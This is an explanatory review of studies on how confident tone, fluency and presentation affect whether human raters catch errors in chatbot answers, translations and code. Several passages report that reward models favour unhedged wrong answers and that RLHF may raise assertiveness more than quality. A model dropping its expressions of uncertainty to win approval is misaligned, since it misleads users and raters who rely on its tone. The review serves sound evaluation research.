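Misrepresentations of the request show the same pattern, even though raters could catch them by comparing the answer with the text on the screen. The crowd reported 58% as many as the researchers in cautious answers and 13% as many in assertive ones. Repetition is even easier to check, yet the crowd marked it in 1.2% of assertive answers and the researchers in 10.5%. The researchers' repetition figure is based on only six outputs, but the gap is consistent with the idea that people read confident answers less critically, whatever kind of error they are looking for.

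The researchers had also predicted the bias they were testing for, and they could tell an answer's tone from reading it, so they may have searched the assertive answers harder for errors. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The conclusion that the crowd was wrong to trust the assertive answers depends on those labels, although the threefold difference in the crowd's own judgements does not.

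Crowd workers reported factual errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones, so complex wording made no clear difference. The researchers had suspected that long words make a writer seem knowledgeable and therefore believable. When they checked the answers, they found errors in 11 of 59 complex answers and 15 of 60 simple ones. They conclude that complex answers were less likely to be wrong, but a difference of four errors could easily be due to chance.

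These results don't test the effect of fluency, because both the hesitant and the confident answers were nearly always well written. Grammar and spelling mistakes were so rare in the earlier study that Hosking and colleagues dropped them from the checklist for the tone study.

### Changing only the words of confidence

A later experiment comes closer to isolating tone. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 crowd workers one explanation of a moral judgement about a scene in a picture. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted error, either a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers varied the words that express certainty, using "may" and "seems" in one version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in another. The versions were almost the same length.

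Workers said the reasoning contained a factual or logical error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The effect is much smaller than in the study by Hosking and colleagues, but it is better evidence that tone itself matters, because the tone instructions in that study also changed the content and length.

It is less clear that workers missed more errors, because the three percentages seem to include the sound explanations. Workers flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations, 39.4% of those with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. The average across all four groups is 48%, close to the average across the three tones, while the average for the flawed explanations alone is 58%. A confident tone may therefore have led workers to flag fewer sound explanations as well as fewer flawed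 ones. Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for missing steps, so the confident tone probably did hide some errors.

The same experiment provides more evidence that a general impression affects the search for errors. Workers flagged 4% of the sound explanations when the model's moral verdict matched the standard answer, but 27% when it didn't. These explanations had passed a check for all three kinds of error, and many workers seem to have objected to the verdict more than to the reasoning. Some may have reasonably assumed that an argument for a wrong conclusion must have a flaw.

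### Hesitation in the right places

If confident wording makes people less careful, developers might make models sound less sure. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested when that helps. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI system picks a piece and places it. Participants read a record of the conversation without seeing the board and decided whether to accept the system's move. About 36% of the moves were correct.

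| The system's message | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| With the description, and doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 50.2% | 60.1% |

With the original wording, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description helped because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for. Expressions of doubt helped further when the researchers, who knew which moves were wrong, chose where to put them.

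A real system has to rely on its own estimate of uncertainty, and here that estimate was poor. It attached doubt to 29 wrong moves but also to 13 correct ones, and participants' acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. If every move that participants didn't accept counts as flagged, the average rates give a d′ of about 0.6 for the description alone, 1.0 with well-placed doubt and 0.25 with the model's own doubt. The drop from 0.6 to 0.25 could be chance, but the model's doubts clearly didn't make people better at telling right from wrong, and mostly made them less willing to accept moves of either kind.

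This is a reason to be careful with the 57% for cautious answers in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Their instruction made the models hesitant about every request, whether or not the answer was right. Raters may have responded by marking more of both the right and the wrong answers.

### How much a model's tone reveals

Raters can't rely on a confident tone, because models often give wrong answers without sounding unsure. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version that left out what the question was about, and coded how certain the answers sounded. The models used phrases such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A rater who flagged only hedged answers would catch about a quarter of the errors and wrongly flag one right answer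 in nine.

Suppose a rater is given one right and one wrong answer, each chosen at random, and guesses that the one that sounds less certain is wrong. Counting ties as half, the guess would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The tone of the models' answers therefore gives a rater some information about which are wrong, but not enough to skip checking the facts.

Wrong answers can sound sure without emphatic language. Sadi and colleagues put only 2.1% of the wrong answers in their most assertive category, which covers words like "definitely". Most were plain statements or used mild qualifiers such as "likely". Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

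In an experiment by Rathi and colleagues, bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with strongly worded openings 65% of the time on average. In a separate test, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The experiment measured willingness to rely on an answer, so it doesn't show how often people catch errors. But people who rely on a wrong answer without checking it are unlikely to discover the error.

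### Confidence and higher scores

In the tone study, answers rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores. Hosking and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They point out that either rating could influence the other, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good. The wording of the question probably raised the correlation, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and people are likely to find a good answer persuasive.

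Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have raised its assertiveness more than its quality, but they call the evidence preliminary. They mainly compared Llama 2 with Command 52B, which Cohere had trained on human preference scores without RLHF. The two models also differ in size, developer and training data, any of which could affect how they sound. Wen and colleagues later tested more directly whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

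More recent work on reward models makes the suggestion more plausible. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with an admission of uncertainty. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the admission. Adding the admission to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model to score well on such a reward model would encourage it to drop its hedges even when it was likely to be wrong. The experiment didn't test how the reward models acquired this preference, so we can't conclude from it that human raters were the source.

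## Experiments that vary fluency and errors separately

We can't tell from the tone experiments or from Wu and Aji's study whether good writing makes people miss errors they would catch in clumsy prose. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, mostly with single sentences and with readers who already know the facts.

### The Moses illusion

When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even though they usually know that it was Noah in the Bible. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect in 1981. They gave people four questions of this kind, after telling them that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. On average, people answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, despite having the relevant knowledge (summarised in Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money,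 and multiple-choice*).

Erickson and Mattson then turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people whether they were true. The error rate fell to 26.5%. This may be because the statement puts the name first, while the question directs attention to the number of animals. Judging truth instead of supplying an answer may also have helped. Rating a model's answer is more like judging a statement than answering a question, and people still accepted about a quarter of the false statements.

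In a third study, Erickson and Mattson replaced Noah with Moses, Adam, Abraham or Nixon. More people missed the error when the substitute was closer in meaning to Noah, and the illusion disappeared with Nixon. Later researchers found that similar-sounding names also strengthen the illusion.

The leading explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares the question only roughly with what they remember. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) describes a quick check for a possible mismatch, followed by a careful inspection if the check finds one. Moses usually passes the quick check because he and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gave commands involving water. Nixon doesn't pass, so the reader inspects the question carefully.

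Most people who answer a question containing a wrong name probably never notice the error. Reder and Kusbit tested whether people instead notice it and politely answer the question they think the speaker meant. They told some people to take questions literally and others to ignore small inconsistencies. If people were noticing the errors and choosing to overlook them, the literal task should have been easier, since it doesn't require that extra step. But people did better when told to ignore inconsistencies.

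If the partial matching account is right, an error can escape notice in any kind of prose, provided it is close enough to the truth. A reader who knows roughly when doctors began using insulin would probably notice the error if the text said 1731, but might miss it if the text said 1931. The account also predicts that knowing the right answer won't always help, because the reader may never compare it with the text.

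### Easy and hard fonts

Song and Schwarz asked whether the illusion also depends on how easy the question is to read. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Unlike the fluency of the text itself, it also depends on how the text is presented and to whom. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists print fonts, handwriting, the contrast between text and background, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the things that affect it. Changing the font lets experimenters make text harder to read without changing the words.

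In the first experiment, 32 undergraduates answered two questions set in either black Arial or grey Brush Script, a typeface that imitates handwriting. Ten other students had rated the Arial 6.8 out of 7 for ease of reading, on average, and the Brush Script 4.2. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, gave an example, and asked the students to write "can't say" for such questions. One question had a correct answer and asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The other was the Moses question. A second experiment, with 60 undergraduates, kept the Switzerland question but replaced the Moses question with one that asked what swallowed Joshua, instead of Jonah, in the Bible.

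In a student project, *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, Kwon (2024) repeated the first experiment online with 52 people. Kwon excluded one of them from the Moses results for not knowing the story.

| Experiment | Answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | "Two" (wrong) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| | "Can't say" (right) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
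| | Switzerland (right) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | "Whale" or "fish" (wrong) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| | "Can't say" (right) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| | Switzerland (right) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Kwon, Moses | "Two" (wrong) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| | "Can't say" (right) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| | Switzerland (right) | 13 of 26 (50%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

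In all three experiments, fewer people fell for the distorted question when it was hard to read. Song and Schwarz also found that the hard-to-read font lowered the number of correct answers to the undistorted question. Nobody called that question unanswerable, but students who saw it in Brush Script more often wrote "don't know" or, in the first experiment, named another country.

Their explanation is that people mistake ease for familiarity. Familiar material is easier to read, so readers who find a sentence easy tend to feel they have seen its content before, even when only the typeface makes it easy. Readers assume that other people probably believe a claim that feels familiar, so it seems more likely to be true and less in need of checking. They then go with the first answer that comes to mind, which works well when the question is sound but is a mistake when it is distorted.

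Song and Schwarz draw partly on earlier experiments about how people judge truth. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is a city in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people were more likely to call the easy-to-read statements true. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh changed the wording instead and found that people believed a rhyming saying such as "woes unite foes" more readily than a non-rhyming version with the same meaning. The rhyme experiment is closer to what raters deal with, since model output nearly always appears in a clear font.

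The Reber and Schwarz result could arise just because readers are more willing to accept any statement that is easy to read. The Moses results suggest that easy reading can also make people worse at telling correct text from incorrect text, since the hard font helped people catch the flawed question and led no one to reject the sound one.

A simpler explanation for the font results is that people read a difficult font more slowly and so pay more attention to each word. Song and Schwarz reject it because paying more attention shouldn't make people worse at the question whose correct answer is Switzerland. But the drop in correct answers to that question is the weakest part of their results. It could easily be chance in their second experiment, and in Kwon's replication the share of correct answers was slightly higher with the hard font. If a hard font doesn't hurt performance on sound questions,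 slower reading would be enough to explain the results without familiarity.

### How reliable are the font effects?

Kwon's main result only just agrees with the original. The reported p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the font made no difference, is 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups this small, gives 0.075 for Kwon's result and about 0.05 for Song and Schwarz's first experiment. Few of Kwon's participants wrote "can't say", whichever font they read. When Kwon also counted people who showed in some other way that they had noticed the error, the figures were 1 of 25 for the easy font and 7 of 26 for the hard one. This difference is larger, but the team sorted those answers by hand, and this was not their planned main test.

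Kwon also estimates that an experiment as small as the original had only a 59% chance of detecting an effect of the size Song and Schwarz reported. Studies this small tend to overestimate the effect when they find a significant result.

Studies of whether hard-to-read fonts help in other tasks have had mixed results. Alter and colleagues found that people reasoned more accurately about problems printed in such a font, but *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* reports that others have had difficulty replicating this. It adds that both the original study and a later one by Thompson and colleagues measured only the proportion of correct answers, so neither could separate a change in discrimination from a change in threshold. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* lists reported benefits for learning, reasoning and spotting distorted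 questions, but also cites five studies that failed to find or replicate such effects.

Hard-to-read text probably weakens the Moses illusion somewhat, but the three experiments involved fewer than 150 people, each of whom saw a single distorted question. The evidence for this effect is much weaker than the evidence for the illusion itself, which many studies have found.

It's also unclear how far results about fonts apply to grammar. Song and Schwarz expect a hard-to-read font to lose its effect once people realise that the font is making the text difficult. But bad grammar could give raters a good reason to be on guard, because a writer who is careless with language may also be careless with facts.

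### Fluent and curt chatbots

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University varied both fluency and errors in chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings*. The readers had passed a quiz on the subject. The chatbot's language was either fluent or not, and its answers either contained false statements or didn't. Unlike Wu and Aji's study, this design included answers that were both false and badly written.

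According to Radboud University's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, people rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. This is striking because the raters knew the books or films well enough to pass a quiz. If language and accuracy both affected the ratings, fluent language raised them on average about as much as false statements lowered them.

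But we can't tell from that comparison whether fluency hid the errors. The following imaginary ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show two ways a false but fluent chatbot could score the same as a correct but curt one.

| | Fluent, correct | Fluent, false | Curt, correct | Curt, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency earns a bonus | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Fluency hides errors | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

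In the top row, false statements lower the chatbot's score by one point whether its language is fluent or curt. Readers like fluent language and dislike errors, and the two preferences cancel out. In the bottom row, false statements lower a curt chatbot's score by two points but a fluent one's by only 0.2. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. Only the bottom row fits the idea that fluency keeps readers from noticing mistakes.

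Even an interaction would leave some doubt, because credibility ratings don't directly measure detection. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, a review of how people respond to false chatbot answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) complain that researchers often confuse three things: recognising that an answer is or may be wrong, checking it against another source, and relying on it. A credibility rating is probably closest to willingness to rely on the answer. To measure recognition, researchers would have to ask readers to mark the false statements and compare how many they found in fluent and in clumsy text.

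A "curt" answer may also be shorter and less friendly as well as less fluent, and length and tone can each affect ratings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports, for example, that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". So the Radboud result is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can make up for false statements in people's ratings, but it doesn't show that readers overlooked those statements because the grammar was good.

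### Small fabrications, large ones and a warning

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, varied the size of the falsehood. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each question, GPT-3.5 wrote a true answer, one with subtle fabrications and one with obvious ones. When the question was about the colour of the sun seen from space, the true answer was white. In the minor fabrication it was "a pale violet hue". In the major one, space agencies had kept the colour a closely guarded secret, and recent revelations had shown it to be neon green.

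The 419 participants, recruited online in the United States, each saw 18 answers, six of each kind. They could click "like", "dislike" or "share" on each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. For about half of them, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| | True answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rating, all participants | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
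| Accuracy rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Accuracy rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Identified as false, no warning | – | 25% | 48% |
| Identified as false, with warning | – | 32% | 57% |
| Liked, all participants | 71% | 52% | 34% |

Participants who saw no warning rated even minor fabrications about 0.7 points lower on average than true answers, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Nahar and colleagues describe these participants' detection rates as at or below chance, which understates how well they did. The average rating for minor fabrications was just above the middle of the scale, so many participants may have been unsure about them rather than convinced.

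All three versions were fluent, so people evidently can notice errors in fluent text, and they notice large ones more often. But the fabrications also differed in style. The minor version of the sun answer opens with "Surprisingly", and the major version reads like a conspiracy theory. Some participants may have reacted to the sensational wording rather than the false colour. If so, the same errors would have been harder to catch in sober prose.

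The warning lowered the ratings of both kinds of fabrication but left the ratings of true answers almost unchanged. People seem to have got slightly better at telling true from false instead of just becoming stricter. By contrast, some earlier research on news had found that warnings also reduce trust in authentic reports, and in the study by Poelitz and colleagues, the model's own expressions of doubt made people reject both right and wrong moves.

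But the benefit was small. The warning widened the rating gap between true answers and minor fabrications from 0.69 to 0.87 points, and people still missed about two thirds of the minor fabrications. Whether an answer was true, slightly false or very false affected its rating far more than the warning did.

The clicks are closer to everyday feedback than the accuracy ratings are, because participants could like or dislike an answer before they had to judge its accuracy. They liked more than half of the minor fabrications. The warning led people to dislike more false answers, but it had no clear effect on how many they liked or shared. Nahar and colleagues suggest that liking also depends on the topic, the tone and a person's emotions. Training a model on likes would reward many minor fabrications, though true answers would get more likes on average.

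### Does knowing the subject help?

Nahar and colleagues point out that being more careful can't help people who lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people who do have the knowledge use it. They gave 200 online participants 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted in the same way as the Moses question. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form", and they told participants in the instructions that some questions were impossible to answer. Afterwards, participants answered a direct question about each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark.

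On average, participants fell for 54% of the distorted questions, and for 52% of those where they later gave the right name. Since they knew the right name about 73% of the time, these figures imply that they fell for roughly 60% of the questions where they didn't know it, so knowing the name helped, but surprisingly little.

Participants called about a third of the distorted questions unanswerable, but only around 2% of the sound ones, so they were nearly always right when they objected. They didn't object to most of the distorted questions, even though they could call any question unanswerable.

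Deeper knowledge may offer more protection. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite research by Cantor and Marsh in which expertise reduced the illusion. Experts probably remember their subject in more detail, so they are less likely to accept a wrong name as a rough match. But answering a question about a fact, or passing a general quiz as the Radboud readers did, takes much less knowledge than expertise does.

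Paying participants for accuracy helped only a little. In another laboratory experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach, with 315 participants, some gained 30 cents for every correct answer and lost 30 cents for every wrong one, up to €12 on top of their basic pay. They fell for 8.05 of the 20 distorted questions on average, compared with 9.58 for those without the incentive. They were no more likely to call sound questions unanswerable, so the incentive doesn't seem to have made them suspicious of every question.

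All of these people had been told that some questions were flawed. A rater judging whether an answer is helpful and well organised has less reason to examine each name and date, so knowledge probably protects that rater even less. Changing the task may reduce errors more than paying people to try harder. The incentive reduced errors by about a sixth, whereas Erickson and Mattson cut the error rate by about half when they switched to true-or-false statements with the suspect name at the front. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and questions, but it suggests that raters with the right knowledge need their attention drawn to the particular claim.

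## Errors found when the same text is checked again more closely

In the Moses experiments, the researchers knew where the error was because they had inserted it. Other researchers had people recheck translations, news paragraphs, programming advice and medical answers more closely to find mistakes that models had made on their own. None of these studies varied how fluent the text was, so they can't show whether fluency made people miss the mistakes.

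### Translations with the original in view

Translation researchers distinguish fluency from adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning a translation keeps. Suppose a German lease gives a tenant 30 days to object, but the English translation reads "The tenant has 13 days to object." Someone who reads only the English can see that the sentence is fluent but can't tell that the number is wrong.

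The distinction between fluency and accuracy goes back at least to 1966, when the ALPAC report on machine translation proposed rating "intelligibility" and "fidelity". The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest, collected ratings of both adequacy and fluency in 2006. Since 2017 its official scores have focused on adequacy, partly because an earlier analysis had found the two qualities highly correlated. That correlation makes sense for weak systems, since a garbled sentence tends to lose its meaning too.

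Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, rechecked news translations from the 2020 contest. For each of two language pairs, they took ten sets of translations, a few by people and the rest by machines. Six professional translators per pair read whole documents with the original beside the translation and marked the errors in each segment, which is about a sentence long. A major error added five points to the segment's score, most minor errors added one, and a segment too garbled to annotate got 25, so lower scores are better.

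For the contest's own Chinese–English ratings, 115 crowd workers compared each translation with a human translator's English version, without seeing the Chinese. For English–German, 100 researchers and translators rated the translations against the English original.

| Translations | Contest rank | Professionals' rank | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, human translator | 9 of 9 | 2 of 10 | 3.62 |
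| Chinese–English, VolcTrans (machine) | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 5.03 |
| Chinese–English, DiDi (machine) | 2 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 5.48 |
| English–German, human paraphrase | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1.41 |
| English–German, OPPO (machine) | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2.25 |

The crowd workers ranked a professional's translation below all eight machine systems, while the professional raters ranked it well above all of them. The crowd workers probably missed errors in the machine output, but their task may also have misled them. A rater who has only a reference translation for comparison can mark down a correct translation just for using different words.

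Similarly, the English–German paraphrase, for which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could, came last in the contest but third when professionals rated it. Freitag and colleagues think less skilled raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. If so, part of the disagreement comes from those raters wrongly marking down good translations.

Two extra sets of ratings allow a cleaner comparison. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals scored the same translations from 0 to 6, this time with the original beside each one. For English–German, the crowd gave the best set 5.31 and the worst 4.85, a gap of 0.46 points. The professionals gave the same two sets 5.16 and 3.32, a gap of 1.84. They scored the best translations about the same as the crowd did but the worst ones much lower, so they were better at telling good translations from bad.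 If they had only been stricter, both scores would have dropped by a similar amount.

The professionals' simple scores also ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the detailed error marking did. So for ranking whole systems, who rated the text mattered more than whether they marked each error. The two methods agreed much less about individual segments.

Most of the major errors were errors of meaning. In Freitag and colleagues' counts, accuracy errors made up about 83% of them for English–German and 77% for Chinese–English, while fluency errors made up only 5% and 7%. Machine translations from Chinese had 1.5 times as many penalty points for accuracy as human translations but only 1.1 times as many for fluency, so a rater who judged by fluency would have seen almost no difference between them.

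Raters can miss errors even when they see the original. According to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), raters who see one sentence at a time can't detect errors that only show up across sentences, as when a translation gives the same company two different names.

Professionals miss errors too. In the study by Riley and colleagues, translators marked new errors when they checked text again. They changed their own earlier marks least, other translators' marks more and an automatic system's marks most. A second look by the same person is therefore probably a weaker check than one by a colleague.

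### Ten readers for one paragraph

By 2021, researchers had reported that crowd workers could no longer reliably tell text by GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, from text by people. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, instead asked workers to mark particular problems in the text. Their span annotation method, Scarecrow, is designed for non-experts.

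Researchers took the first sentence of a news article and had a model continue it for a paragraph. The models were a small and a large GPT-2, Grover (the size of the large GPT-2 but trained on news) and GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Workers read the models' paragraphs and, for comparison, the real continuations, without knowing which were which. Each worker first had to take a paid training course and score at least 90 out of 100 on its test. Workers typically spent about three and a half minutes on a paragraph.

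The last column of this table compares each worker with the other nine who read the same paragraph. It gives the share of the words marked by those nine that the worker also marked with the same label.

| Type | Example or meaning | Change with model size | Found by one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and usage | "emoticons" for "emotions" | Levelled off before GPT-3 | 4% |
| Off-prompt | Unrelated to the opening sentence, or contradicts it | Levelled off before GPT-3 | 31% |
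| Redundant | Repeats itself | Rose in larger models | 35% |
| Self-contradiction | Layoffs, but no cut in hours | Rose in medium-sized models | 9% |
| Incoherent | Confusing in some other way | Fell | 15% |
| Bad maths | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | Levelled off before GPT-3 | 14% |
| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Japan | Fell | 3% |
| Commonsense | 100,000 astronauts at work in space | Fell | 2% |
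| Needs Google | A claim the reader would have to look up | Highest in human text | 20% |
| Technical jargon | "photovoltaic" | Highest in human text | 12% |

The small GPT-2 rarely contradicted itself because its text was too incoherent to contain clear statements it could later reverse. So one kind of error can increase because the writing has improved.

Dou and colleagues told workers not to look anything up. If workers knew a claim was false, they marked it as an encyclopedic error, and if they couldn't tell, they marked it "needs Google". For 50 GPT-3 paragraphs with ten readers each, workers made about 483 "needs Google" marks on average and only 14 encyclopedic ones. Workers who marked a false claim "needs Google" had at least noticed that they couldn't judge it, so they didn't necessarily miss the error. But someone giving a single overall rating has no such label and must either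 look the claim up or let it pass.

The researchers used ten workers per paragraph because pilot tests had shown that each worker had only a low to moderate chance of spotting any given error. The figures in the table's last column understate how well single workers did, because they require the same words and the same label, and because some of the other workers' marks were wrong. Even so, single workers found repetition and changes of subject far more often than false facts.

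Ten workers may not have been enough to find the rarer errors. When one worker marked a word as off-prompt, at least one of the other nine agreed 61% of the time, compared with 12% for encyclopedic errors. If only one worker in ten noticed each of most encyclopedic errors, an eleventh would probably have found more. But many of the marks made by only one worker may instead have been false alarms.

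A further check suggests that many of the errors workers marked were not real. One of the researchers reread samples of the marked passages from human-written articles and from GPT-3 at its best settings. Workers had marked about as many errors in GPT-3's text as in the articles, but the researcher judged 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text to be legitimate and only 9% of those on the articles. If the totals were equal, GPT-3's text had about five times as many real errors as the articles.

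Dou and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to spot errors in better text, but the figures may have a simpler cause. Good text contains few real errors, so false alarms will make up most of the marks even if workers raise them at the same rate as in worse text. The researcher also reread only passages that workers had marked, so the check can't show how many errors all ten workers missed.

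### Wrong programming answers

Scarecrow's workers had nothing to check a claim against, but programmers can often run the code. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) tested how much that helps, using questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers.

Researchers put 517 questions to the free version of ChatGPT and checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources. The work took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. The rate was 45% for the most popular questions and 58% for the least popular, for which a reader probably has fewer other sources. These figures describe a model from 2023 that later ones have far surpassed.

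Only 2% of the errors in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, which stop a program from running at all. Another 48% were logic errors, and in 39% the code misused existing functions or called ones that didn't exist. Many of ChatGPT's prose answers would have been sensible replies to a different question. When someone asked why a web page didn't show its file upload option, ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and security settings, but the fix was to add a label to one line of the page.

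Kabir and colleagues then watched 12 people, mostly students with at least three years' programming experience, judge answers to eight of the questions. ChatGPT had answered five of these incorrectly. For each question, participants rated ChatGPT's answer and a human one without knowing which was which. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but they couldn't open Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and completed about five questions on average, or roughly two minutes per answer.

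Participants failed to identify ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. They rated ChatGPT's answers 56 times, so this figure probably rests on about 35 judgements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a little over half. The researchers don't report how often participants rejected ChatGPT's correct answers. But participants gave the human answers an average of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.2, so they weren't equally suspicious of everything.

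When Kabir and colleagues asked participants about the errors they had overlooked, seven of the 12 mentioned explanations that seemed logical and insightful, or solutions that were thorough and easy to read. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, and two said ChatGPT sounded like a person. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors, but a study of 12 people could easily fail to detect one.

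These reasons fit the idea that polish hides errors, but the participants gave them after learning that they had been wrong. People who never noticed an error can't easily say what kept them from noticing it. Readability was only one of several reasons participants mentioned, and ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in other ways. They were longer on average, and in a separate sample of 2,000 questions they were more formal and used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often. Participants most often missed errors that took a lot of work to check, such as those that required running code or reading long documentation, so the difficulty of checking may explain the missed errors as much as style does.

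Participants in the study preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly, so about 63% of those preferred answers would have been wrong if participants had ignored correctness. The difference between 77% and 63% could be chance, because there were around 20 such choices. Even so, participants' preferences for ChatGPT's answers showed no sign of favouring the correct ones.

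*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern over three rounds in which people evaluated answers from several chatbots. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well-formed. They also tended to treat separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance, as one. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it's hard to know how much of this was due to density.

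### Medical answers that looked correct

The most thorough and most recent recheck is *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), which collected 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, mainly about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Most of the errors were the models' own, but 140 answers came from a model instructed to insert a false statement.

The first-pass annotators were eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section, usually a paragraph or list item at a time. GPT-5 then checked the same sections for factual errors. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections for a second review, nearly all because the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5.

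| Who had flagged the section | Sections |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 but no annotator | 389 |
| At least one annotator and GPT-5 | 203 |
| At least one annotator but not GPT-5 | 207 |
| Nobody, in answers meant to contain a planted error | 35 |

Both general practitioners and fact-checkers reviewed all 834 sections. The fact-checkers were online workers whose fact-checking skill had been tested, and they had to look for published evidence. Both groups saw the comments that annotators and GPT-5 had left. The doctors found errors in 703 sections and the fact-checkers in 629, with a split verdict counted as half a section.

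A first-pass annotator caught 21% of the errors in the sections they had read, according to the doctors' verdicts, or 20% according to the fact-checkers'. The annotators rarely raised false alarms. When they flagged a section, the doctors agreed 87% of the time and the fact-checkers 75%.

The doctors upheld 530 of GPT-5's 592 flags. Even if all 62 rejected flags were among the 389 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged, at least 327 of those sections contained an error that no annotator had reported. The same calculation for the fact-checkers gives at least 311. So all the annotators together found little more than half of the errors.

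GPT-5 also missed errors, passing 173 sections in which the doctors found one and 115 in which the fact-checkers did. Everyone had missed the error in at most 35 of these sections, so people had caught at least 138 of the model's misses by the doctors' count and 80 by the fact-checkers'. The true number of errors is probably higher, because most sections that nobody flagged never got a second review.

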